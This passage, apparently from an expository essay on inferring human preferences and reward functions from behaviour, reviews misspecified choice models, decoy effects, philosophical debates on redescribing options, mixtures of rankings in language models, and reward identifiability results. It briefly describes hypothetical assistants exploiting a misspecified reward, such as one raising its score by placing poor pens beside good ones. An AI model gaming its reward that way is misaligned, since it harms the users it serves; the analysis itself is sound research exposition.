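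The arithmetic is similar for the log-likelihood. Suppose the false model gives another boring day a probability of 99% every day. Its penalty is about 0.01 for each of the first 99 days and 4.6 for the last, for a total of 5.6. Suppose another model has the right goal but predicts the steps a little less precisely, giving the correct action a probability of 94% each day. Its total penalty is 6.2. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model that is completely wrong about what the person wants.

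Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. Real records contain more detail than "boring task" repeated 99 times, and the way someone studies might show that they are preparing for an exam. They answer with a case from language modelling. Sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory, so researchers expected models with trees to beat models that treated a sentence as a sequence of words, but the sequence models were better at predicting the next word. Trees seem to matter mainly in rare sentences, just as the goal in the example matters only on the last day.

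The data may also omit the last day, day 100, in which case the false model makes no mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online services can record a student reading course notes daily but capture much less about the exam and the internship that follows it.

A model that invents a wish to reset passwords loses just as little accuracy. People forget some strings of characters and not others, and even models that allow for limited information have trouble representing this. The invented wish still predicts behavior quite well, since the person will probably reset a password again next month.

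### Where the invented cause is harmless

A misspecified model is safest when it is used to predict more of the same. If the shop leaves its displays as they are, the false taste for premium goods still gives the right amount of premium stock to order for next week. Steinhardt notes that economists who only want predictions can leave out the latent variable and relate choices directly to what they observe, which they call a reduced form model. The predictions are the same whether the analyst calls 0.68 a taste or a correction for the shelf.

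An invented cause can even improve a model's predictions. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which people choose a pet, and dog people are more likely than cat people to see a menu that includes fish. The share choosing a dog is 50% when the menu has no fish and 70% when it does. Yet fish affect nobody's choice, and if the whole population saw either menu, 62.5% would choose a dog. A model that invents a rule by which fish make dogs more attractive will predict new data from the same source better than a model without the rule. Tomlinson and colleagues accept this use, as long as nobody relies on the model to predict what people would choose if menus were assigned differently.

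This makes the usual check on a model unreliable. Modellers normally test on data they held back from training, but that data comes from the same menus. Tomlinson and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 items and 10,000 choices per trial, and varied how strongly each person's menu favoured items that person already liked. As this bias grew, a plain logit model scored better on held-back choices even though it was getting worse at describing preferences, as its falling scores on choices from random menus showed.

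### Where it does damage

The simplest way to expose the error is to test the model on a new menu. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) uses data on people's first and second choices of books. The second choices show which book replaces a favourite, and without them the error would not have been visible. The paper tests a mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between buyers so that similar books can compete more closely. When its measures of similarity are poor, as they were here, such a model tends to discard them and move towards the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the buyers of a missing book spread over the remaining ones in proportion to their popularity. The uncorrected model predicted that readers would switch to *Please Tell Me*, the most popular title in the data, but the second choices pointed to other books.

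Tomlinson and colleagues found signs of a similar error in hotel searches on Expedia, though there is no such record of second choices for hotels. When they reweighted the data to approximate what people would have chosen from random lists of hotels, high prices put people off much less than the original fit implied. They suggest this is because the site already shows people the kind of hotels they want, which leaves price as the main thing to choose on. A model trained on these searches infers that customers care a great deal about price and rather little about location. A travel company that used it to choose which hotels to show could end up offering cheap hotels in the wrong part of town.

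Interventions lead to errors for a related reason, because they change the real cause that the invented one stood in for. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a short-cut to the day-100 goal appeared, the model would predict that the person carries on with the boring tasks. An assistant built on that model might not mention the short-cut and might supply more boring tasks instead. Given the password model, it might schedule the resets when the person needs a password manager. And after six days of watching Alice, it could reasonably remove the task from her calendar, three days before she would have done it.

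Such an intervention would at least produce a surprise, and so a chance to correct the model, but other interventions produce data that seem to support it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies a firm that sets prices by posterior sampling. In each period, the firm randomly draws one of its candidate models of demand, favoring the more probable ones, and charges the price that would be best if that model were correct. Suppose the firm has two models, both wrong, that recommend different prices. If each model fits better than the other at the price it recommends, the firm ends up charging one price forever, and it may be the worse one. If each fits worse than the other at its own price, the firm never settles on either. The firm reliably ends up with the better model if that model is closer to the truth at both prices.

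The shop could easily fall into the first of these situations. The manager believes that customers love premium goods, so he or she gives those goods more space and keeps the decoys beside them, and premium goods continue to make up 65% of sales. An experiment without the decoys would refute the belief in a week or so, but the manager has no reason to try one while holding that belief.

Optimising an inferred reward is even more dangerous than forecasting with it. A forecast evaluates the products it is given, but an optimiser searches for whatever the model scores highest, which is likely to include things the model overrates. In the same example, again with invented numbers, a manufacturer can add degrees of premium finish. The model assigns each degree a utility of 0.68, and each raises the price by an amount worth 0.40 in utility to the buyer, so the model predicts a net gain of 0.28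 per degree. Buyers don't care about the finish, so they actually lose 0.40 per degree. With one degree, the model predicts that buyers will choose the new version over the plain one 57% of the time, but the real figure is 40%. With ten degrees, the prediction rises to 94% while the real figure falls to about 2%.

Training a language model against a reward model applies the same kind of pressure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each possible answer by an exponential of its reward. This raises the average quality of the answers if the reward tracks real quality, but Gans finds that it can amplify the mistake if the learned reward departs from real quality. An answer with a spurious bonus of 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative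 to an equally good answer without it. Doubling the strength of the tilt raises that factor to about 7.4, and tripling it raises the factor to about 20.

Small mistakes about how people choose do not always cause large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small, adversarially chosen errors in the choice model can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error.

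## Can any behaviour be made to look rational by adding hidden features?

When no single utility fits the shop's sales, an analyst can still assume that buyers are consistent. The analyst could count a premium product beside a decoy as a different option from the same product on its own, or suppose that buyers fall into hidden types, each with its own fixed ranking. Redescribing the options can make any choices look consistent, so a good fit is very weak evidence that the buyers are. Hidden types can't fit every pattern of choices, but they can fit the choices of someone who has no ranking at all.

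### The last apple in the bowl

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who takes nothing if the fruit bowl holds one apple, but takes one apple if it holds two. Adding the second apple reverses her preference between an apple and nothing, which no context-free utility allows. She is being polite, since taking the last apple would leave none for anyone else. Sen also describes someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, and so wants a given slice only when a larger one is on the plate.

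A menu can also change what people believe. In a 1957 example from Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner doesn't want frog's legs but takes them as a sign of a good kitchen, whose steak is worth ordering.

Reasons of this kind can even make choices circular. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells another of Sen's examples, in which a host offers two desserts and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one.

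These choices all become consistent if the description of each option includes what the chooser cares about. A polite person ranks "the last apple" below taking nothing, and "an apple, with another left in the bowl" above taking nothing. But the record of choices doesn't include the politeness, so the analyst has to supply it. Sen concludes that choices alone can never show whether a person is consistent, because judging consistency requires outside information about the person's objectives, values or norms.

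### Which redescriptions are justified?

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) reviews a long argument over such repairs, which the philosopher John Broome started in 1991 with a character called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering just to stay at home. (He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because that choice seems cultured to him.) His ranking is consistent if staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience are different options. Home with a clear conscience comes first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home as a coward.

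Broome saw that this repair works for everybody. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can count "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as two options. The preferences then form a ranking, with the first version of A at the top and the second at the bottom, so transitivity rules out no preferences. (Similarly, every policy is optimal for some reward function.) Followers of David Hume hold that no preference is irrational by itself and that reason only requires preferences to fit together. Broome's point is awkward for them, because if any preferences can be made to fit together, this requirement rules nothing out.

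Filipović uses the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return, to show how this repair can go too far. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Treating Fiat as two different options, depending on whether the alternative is Renault or Volkswagen, makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's, even though his choices look like a plain mistake.

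Broome's remedy is to let two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. If staying at home really is cowardly, the cowardice counts as such a difference, because it makes staying at home worse. The remedy implies that some preferences are irrational in themselves, so it requires giving up the Humean view. It is also hard to apply in some cases. Maurice might avoid staying at home only because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused the real thing. Filipović objects that nobody can say whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to care about it, which is what the principle was supposed to settle.

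James Dreier, another philosopher, would ask Maurice instead. Maurice can never choose between mountaineering and "home, when Rome is the alternative", because staying at home is cowardly once mountaineering is available. But he can imagine the choice. If he would pick home if staying there weren't cowardly, Dreier accepts his ranking as genuine. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences form a circle, or doesn't care what he is turning down, his preferences are irrational. This test needs no list of approved reasons, but Herb can pass it too. He only has to add that he prefers "Fiat, when Renault is the alternative" to Volkswagen, which is consistent with his other feelings.

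Mamou objects that people with good reasons for their choices can also fail the test. In his example, Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing in this story suggests that she would pick "home, when Rome is the alternative" over mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

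This is a bigger problem for someone fitting a model than for Dreier, who could still question Mauricette about other pairs. The model is fitted to only the three choices, and any of three hidden drawbacks would explain them perfectly. There could be something wrong with home when the mountains are available, with Rome when home is available, or with the mountains when Rome is available. Each explanation splits a different option in two, and each predicts a different choice when all three options are available together. If the drawback depends only on what else is available, Maurice, who has the first drawback, goes to Rome. Mauricette, who has the second, goes to the mountains, and a person with the third stays at home.

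Mamou thinks that a separate theory, not decision theory, should determine which descriptions are right. Decision theory assumes that the description already contains everything relevant to the chooser. Filipović replies that Volkswagen's presence is highly relevant to Herb, so Herb's description would qualify. Filipović prefers to leave the options as they are and accept that reason requires transitivity only in some settings.

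### Reasons and inventions

Someone building a preference model needs to know whether an added feature will affect the next choice, but doesn't have to settle whether Maurice is rational. If the guest left the apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should take the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen. Either prediction could turn out wrong. Herb's aversion to "Fiat, when Volkswagen is the alternative" predicts only the choice between Fiat and Volkswagen, which the analyst invented it to explain.

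The number of such features also grows quickly with the number of options. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, so giving each option a separate utility for every pair it appears in takes 2,450 utilities. No set of pairwise choices could contradict this model, and it predicts nothing about pairs missing from the data.

A feature that predicts new choices does not necessarily belong in someone's utility, however. "Displayed beside a worse version" may well predict purchases of products that the shop has never sold, because decoys can work on many kinds of goods. The feature then really influences buyers, but it may not give them a reason to want the product. If buyers learn something true about a nice pen from seeing a poor one beside it, as the frog's legs did for the kitchen, they have grounds to want the nice pen more. They have no such grounds if the poor pen only makes the nice one stand out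 on the shelf, since that doesn't benefit them once they take it home.

Sales data would look the same in both cases. But a shopping assistant that treats the feature as part of what buyers want could raise its score by putting a bad pen next to every good one. So Broome's question about which differences justify a preference matters in practice, and it can't be settled by fitting the data better.

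### Three types that fit a circle

A model can also add hidden types of chooser, rather than hidden features of the options. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Bradley–Terry gives all three options equal utility and predicts an even split in every pair.

Three equally common types, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, fit exactly:

| Ranking | Choice from A and B | Choice from B and C | Choice from C and A |
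|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A, 2/3 | B, 2/3 | C, 2/3 |

These are the adviser's three rankings, but now different people hold them. After 100 comparisons, a model with the three types will typically fit nearly 300 times better than Bradley–Terry.

But the data could also have come from a single judge who has no ranking. Suppose the judge compares each pair on whichever quality stands out, and those qualities favour A over B, B over C and C over A, but a third of the time the judge picks the other option by mistake. The frequencies are the same as before, so the three types still fit exactly. An analyst who saw only the frequencies could report three equal groups of people with different rankings, when the data came from one person using an inconsistent rule.

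If each person keeps the same type across questions, knowing who gave which answer would help distinguish people with fixed rankings from the judge. People with fixed rankings never answer in a circle. The judge's three answers all follow the circle with probability 8/27, and all go against it, forming a circle in the opposite direction, with probability 1/27. A third of the judge's sets of three answers would therefore be circular.

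This evidence disappears if the ranking can change before every answer, as the adviser's does from day to day. If the changes are random, each answer is independent of the others and has the same two-thirds probability under both accounts, so any given sequence of answers is as likely under one account as under the other. Even unlimited data on these pairs could not show whether the judge has three rankings or none.

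Even when a changing ranking correctly explains a person's choices, that doesn't make the person rational. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who, every time an issue comes up, acts as a firm republican or a firm socialist with equal probability. A random utility model describes this politician perfectly, but they would call random choices rational only if the utilities behind them are in some sense coherent with one another, and the politician's are not. By contrast, someone who is always a republican on half the issues and always a socialist on the other half may be quite consistent.

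### What no mixture of types can fit

If the judge never slips, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time, and no mixture of rankings can reproduce this. A ranking can agree with at most two of those three results, because agreeing with all three would make it circular. Averaging over any population of rankings therefore gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) + P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2$$

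This is the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used as their test, rewritten to make the circle easier to see. The perfectly circular judge scores 3, one who slips a tenth of the time scores 2.7, and one who slips a third of the time scores exactly 2. A mixed population can score at most 2, so only the last judge can pass for one. Types that don't exist therefore become easier to fit as the judge becomes more careless. This is a problem because analysts are also most likely to want such types when the data are noisy.

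With larger menus, every mixture of types must also obey the regularity condition, under which adding an option can't raise another option's share. In Simonson and Tversky's experiment, a larger share of people chose a nice pen when a poor one was also offered. No mixture of types can explain this if the two groups they tested had the same mix. If the mix differs between menus, as it does when Wang's food-delivery platform sorts customers by taste before they choose, types can fit this pattern too.

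Even when types fit the data, the data may not show which types they are. Suppose everyone prefers both tea and coffee to both juice and water. In the first of two towns, half the people rank the drinks tea, coffee, juice, water, and the other half rank them coffee, tea, water, juice. The second town is also split evenly between tea lovers and coffee lovers, but there the tea lovers prefer water to juice and the coffee lovers prefer juice to water. Any menu with tea or coffee on it gives the same shares in both towns, because nobody chooses juice or water when a hot drink is available. A menu of only juice and water splits evenly in both. A record of single choices from every possible menu would therefore be identical in the two towns, though a cafe that had run out of hot drinks should offer tea lovers juice in the first town and water in the second.

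### Several rankings inside a language model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, apply hidden types to a single chooser. They asked seven open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, to choose between pairs of items in four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke was funnier and which pedestrian a runaway car should sacrifice. The pedestrians came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public judged such dilemmas.

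Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly. The comparisons used both orders, four wordings of the prompt, and random letters as labels. The models' choices often formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

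To see whether noise could explain this, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate. They fitted the best rising curve from the gap between two items' averages to the chance that one beats the other, and simulated 1,000 data sets from that curve. In nearly every case, the real data had significantly more violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the strict condition on win rates that Bradley–Terry also imposes, than the simulated data. The excess remained when they looked at one prompt wording and one order at a time, so it didn't come from pooling the different versions of the question.

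Strong stochastic transitivity doesn't hold for all random utility models, so Chawla and colleagues overstate this test when they describe it as a test of any such model. It does hold if each option has one fixed score and the noise added to each score is drawn independently from the same distribution. The three types in the table form a random utility model, yet they violate even weak stochastic transitivity. The model that Chawla and colleagues go on to propose is also a random utility model.

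Failing the test also doesn't always rule out a single ranking. In Bower and Balzano's example, the legislative districts fail strong stochastic transitivity even though the majority always follows the order A, B, C. A single ranking can produce such results if some pairs are harder to judge than others, but it can't as easily produce a full cycle like GPT-OSS 20B's.

Chawla and colleagues' alternative is a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, called components. For each answer, the mixture picks one component at random and follows its scores, though with some probability it answers by coin toss instead. They summarise each fit by an effective number of components, which is two for an even split between two components and barely above one for a 99 to 1 split. On the pedestrian task, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The higher figure is hard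 to interpret because it is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five.

For comparison, human data on the pedestrian task give an effective number of 2.57. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, spares doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. A smaller component without a clear label has the remaining weight. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the largest human component (a rank correlation of 0.68). The human data are votes pooled from many people, so the components could well be groups who disagree, as annotators do. This makes the human result plausible, but it's weaker support for the idea that a single network switches between rankings.

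There is some evidence that the language models' components capture something real. Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time, and in most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model. The gains were largest on the pedestrian and half-life tasks. A mixture that had only memorised the circles in its training data would not have predicted the hidden pairs.

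However, the mixture was compared only with models that have one ranking. It could do better because the answers have a pattern that one ranking misses, even if that pattern doesn't consist of several rankings. Each component is transitive because the method requires it, so the fit isn't evidence that the language model has transitive preferences underneath. And because the mixture draws a new component for every answer, it uses only the win counts for each pair, which can't distinguish three changing rankings from one inconsistent judge. The simulations don't address this problem because all their data came from mixtures. They show that the method can find components that exist, but they don't test whether it also reports components when the chooser follows a circular rule.

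The tasks with correct answers give a further reason for caution. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek-R1's components, which together have 41% of the weight, rank it third among the 50 cities, and the largest component ranks it 41st. Nobody would take this for a disagreement about values, and Chawla and colleagues call it "structured confusion". Yet they treat the components of the pedestrian task, which came from the same procedure, as competing systems of value.

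In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit also produced only one component, even though the answers had failed the test for a single set of scores. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, whose excess of violations was among the largest in the study. A single component can't violate strong stochastic transitivity, so the mixture didn't explain the inconsistency in these cases.

Chawla and colleagues say they intend the rankings only as a description of behaviour, not a claim about mechanism, and that the components still lack independent validation. They also say their data can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between items. They suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. An easier check would be to compare their account with one that allows circular preferences, such as a model that judges each pair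 on whichever feature stands out, and see which better predicts the hidden pairs.

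## Would unlimited data on behaviour reveal the reward?

Suppose an analyst had watched someone in every possible situation for long enough to know their policy exactly. How much this reveals about the reward function behind the policy depends on what the analyst knows about how the person turns rewards into actions. An analyst with the right choice model is left with a few specific ambiguities, some of which more varied observations can remove. But if the analyst has to infer the choice model too, the data do not rule out any reward function.

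### A liking for the corner

The walk to the cafe now has two steps, from home to a corner and from the corner to the cafe. Entering the cafe is worth 10, everything else is worth 0, and the discount rate is 0.9. From home, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A second walker could have different rewards: 4.5 for reaching the corner from home, 5 for going on to the cafe, −5 for turning back from the corner, and −0.5 for standing still there. The trip to the cafe is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, and walking to the corner and back is still worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. This walker seems to like the corner, but will always behave the same way as the first one.

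The step from the first reward function to the second is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced as a way to give a learning agent extra rewards as guidance without changing what it should do. Each state $s$ gets a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

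$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. In the example, the corner has a potential of 5, and home and the cafe have 0. Arriving at a state earns its potential and leaving it pays the potential back, so over a whole walk everything cancels except the potential of the starting point:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

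As long as the potential is zero wherever a walk can end, all walks starting from the same place change in value by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

The choice model is correct here, so the liking for the corner is not a spurious latent cause in the sense used so far. It can still mislead anyone who reads the 4.5 as a fact about the walker and overlooks the penalty for leaving.

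### A seat by the window

Chance creates another ambiguity. Suppose half the walker's visits end at a window table and half at the counter, and a visit is worth 10 on average. It might be worth 10 either way, or 20 at the window and 0 at the counter, or the reverse. The walker can't choose the seat, so only the average affects behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this kind of change, called $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

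Redistributing the reward is harmless as long as the chances stay the same. But if the cafe adds window tables and the chance of getting one rises to 90%, a visit is worth 10, 18 and 2 under the three versions. More extreme versions fit the old behaviour just as well. A reward of −127.5 at the window and 147.5 at the counter also averages 10 today, but it would make a visit worth −100 after the change. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the chances attached to an action change, you can pick any average reward for that action in the new environment, and some reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce it.

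Modellers often avoid this problem by letting the reward depend only on the current state and action, which leaves nothing to redistribute. This assumes that the walker doesn't care which seat they get, unless the model treats sitting at the window as a separate state.

### Why mistakes are informative

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, makes no difference to someone who always takes the best action. It does affect a Boltzmann agent whose noise parameter $\beta$ stays the same, because larger rewards then make mistakes rarer. The results of Skalse and colleagues give the full picture:

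| Change to the reward function | Optimal policy | Boltzmann policy, known $\beta$ | Maximum-entropy policy, known $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Next-state redistribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Positive scaling | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Any other change that keeps the best actions best | Same | Changes | Changes |

Optimal behaviour is therefore the least informative. If the walker always goes straight, then going straight is best, but the margin could be 0.1 or 100. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and suggested picking the reward function that most clearly favours the observed policy over its alternatives. That yields a single answer, but the data are no evidence that it is the right one. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Kim,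 Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this familiar example has given the wrong impression that rewards are never identifiable. A maximum-entropy agent with a constant reward would choose evenly among its actions, so a constant reward can't explain any other behaviour by such an agent.

An agent's mistakes carry information about its reward. If a Boltzmann walker with $\beta = 1$ takes the wrong turn 27% of the time, that turn must be worth 1 less than the right one. But we can calculate this difference only by assuming the exact shape of the noise, and real choices often don't fit that shape.

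Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what remains unknown about a maximum-entropy agent whose reward depends only on state and action. With 100 states and four actions per state, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy contains only 300 independent numbers. The missing 100 are the values of the states, which include the rewards that come later. Cao and colleagues prove that the analyst can choose these values freely, and that each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy. An analyst can therefore learn from behaviour how attractive the corner is compared with other places the walker could go, but not how much of the attraction comes from the corner itself and how much from what lies beyond it.

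This doesn't matter when an assistant only has to plan in the same environment. Shaping and redistribution never change which actions are best, so the assistant can use any reward function that fits the behaviour.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues separate present rewards from later ones by adding a second agent with the same reward function. This agent either has a different discount rate or acts in an environment where the same actions lead to different states. If the two agents' situations differ enough, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant.

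The corner example shows how a different discount rate can help reveal the reward. Suppose the cafe closes for good and the discount rate is 0.5. Someone who only wanted the cafe has no reason to leave the house. Someone who gets a reward of 4.5 for reaching the corner and a penalty of 5 for turning back now gains 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 from a round trip, so they should keep walking back and forth. At a discount rate of 0.9, the same round trip gave a net reward of zero.

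Changing only the environment helps reveal the reward if the model attaches rewards to actions rather than to the places they lead. A reward for reaching the corner, paired with an equal penalty for leaving it, cancels out on any map. But suppose the model assigns a reward of 4.5 to turning left at the front door. If roadworks send everyone who turns left straight back home, the model predicts that the walker will keep turning left to collect the 4.5.

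A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second discount rate. With one step left, only the immediate reward counts, and with two steps left the next one counts too, so a person's behaviour at different distances from the deadline separates the two rewards. Kim and colleagues prove a first result of this kind for maximum-entropy agents in environments without chance. The odds between two routes from the same start are $e$ to the power of the difference in their total rewards, so behaviour reveals that difference. Whether it also reveals the reward of each step depends on how varied the routes are. Cao and colleagues show that it does if the agent can stay put at the start and can reach every state with at least one step to spare, the rewards don't change over time, and the analyst knows what the final state is worth.

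Even unlimited data on an agent's behaviour can't reveal which states it prefers if its actions don't affect which state it reaches. Kim and colleagues imagine an agent that moves to a random state whatever it does. One state has a reward 10 higher than the others, but the agent can't make reaching it more likely. It therefore chooses evenly among its actions, as it would if all states were equally good.

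Cao and colleagues' main result also requires two agents who want exactly the same things, and an analyst who knows their discount rates and how noisy their behaviour is. Few pairs of people would meet these conditions. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) instead study an assistant that acts for one person in a series of tasks. Whenever the assistant does worse than the person would have done, the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

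Comparisons, the kind of data behind most reward models, can remove the shaping ambiguity more directly. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of clips of any length determine the reward of every possible step, because a rater can compare a single step with an empty clip. With $\beta = 1$, a walker who likes the corner should prefer the step towards it to an empty clip 99% of the time, while one who only wants the cafe should be indifferent. But this assumes the rater judges only what the clip shows. A rater who knows that the corner leads to the cafe may prefer the step for that reason, and the model would again infer a liking for the corner.

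### When the choice model is unknown too

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong (2017) describes a machine that presses button 0 until somebody else presses button X, and then presses button 1. Each further press of X makes it switch again. Perhaps the machine wants to press button 0, and X works like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press button 1, and X releases it from an annoying obligation. Or perhaps X changes which button it enjoys. All three accounts predict every press correctly, and knowing the machine's whole program doesn't help to choose between them.

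Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) generalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is a choice model that contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and the analyst has to infer it. The analyst already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

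"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce $\pi$. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function.

Caution can't protect an assistant that has to act on behavioural data alone. Whatever it does, it falls short of the best possible result under some reward function by at least half of the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function. This is a worst case, and it would be less alarming if most of those reward functions were absurd, but the analyst would need a reason other than the data to call them absurd.

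Mindermann and Armstrong construct three pairs that fit any behaviour. Here they are for Alice, who spends eight days putting off a tedious task and does it on the ninth:

| Planner | Reward function | The resulting Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the same behaviour for every reward function | Zero for everything | Wants nothing, and runs through her nine days like clockwork |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does each day, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what she does, including each day of delay |
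| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does each day, 0 for anything else | Dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst action |

A plausible explanation also has an absurd counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. Suppose Alice wants to do a task but delays it because of hyperbolic discounting. She would behave identically if she wanted the task left undone and her planner reversed all her preferences before applying the same discounting. An assistant should do opposite things in the two cases.

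### Why simplicity does not remove the absurd pairs

Scientists usually reject absurd explanations because they are needlessly complicated. Kolmogorov complexity measures how complicated an object is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs a higher probability before any data come in, for instance by halving the probability with every extra bit.

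According to Mindermann and Armstrong, such a prior favours the absurd pairs. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function also produces this behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The absurd pairs are hardly any longer. The greedy pair, for example, adds only two lines to the program for the behaviour: one that gives a reward of 1 if an action matches the program's output, and one that picks the action with the highest reward.

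A believable pair has to produce the same behaviour and also specify which parts of it are errors. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, where irrelevant information affects people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include how much of each price is bias, for each person and product, which takes extra bits of information.

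The absurd, greedy pair may even contain the believable one. If the shortest way to compute Alice's behaviour is to simulate someone who cares about her task and discounts hyperbolically, the greedy pair can use that simulation to compute its rewards, which then count each day of delay as something she wants.

These lengths depend on the programming language. If a language has a single symbol for the correct pair, that pair is the simplest, but only because the answer is built into the language. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if it can express the operations behind the absurd pairs in short programs. Any ordinary programming language meets this condition, though it may sound circular, because the operations are little more than a minus sign and a search for the largest number.

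A more serious weakness is that the proof ignores small differences in length, which could decide which account is more probable. If every bit halves the probability, a difference of 20 bits makes the shorter account about a million times more probable. But this doesn't help much with Alice and her reversed counterpart. Two minus signs turn either account into the other, and which one is shorter could depend on a detail of the language that has nothing to do with Alice.

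The claim that believable pairs are longer than the absurd ones is also only a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with evidence that judgments of rationality vary across cultures, between people and even within one person over time, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't imply those judgments. If the conjecture is false, the believable pair is about as short as the absurd ones, and small details of the language again determine which is shortest.

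Mindermann and Armstrong show in an appendix that other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A measure that counts running time need not penalise the greedy planner. Without a shortcut, the planner has to run the program for the behaviour once for every possible action, but it can include one that detects this kind of reward function and runs the program only once. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Mindermann and Armstrong expect other absurd pairs to take their place.

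The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a note introducing a reprint of Armstrong's post, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it only suggests that regularisation, the penalties on complexity that machine learning uses in practice, would fail too. Real models also don't search through all possible programs. The model that Evans and colleagues built, which allows for temptation and false beliefs, will never infer an anti-greedy person, but that is because they excluded such people when they designed it, before it saw any data. The theorem that some planner connects any reward function to any policy doesn't involve complexity, so it holds whatever measure of simplicity a modeller prefers.

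### A bias that keeps coming back

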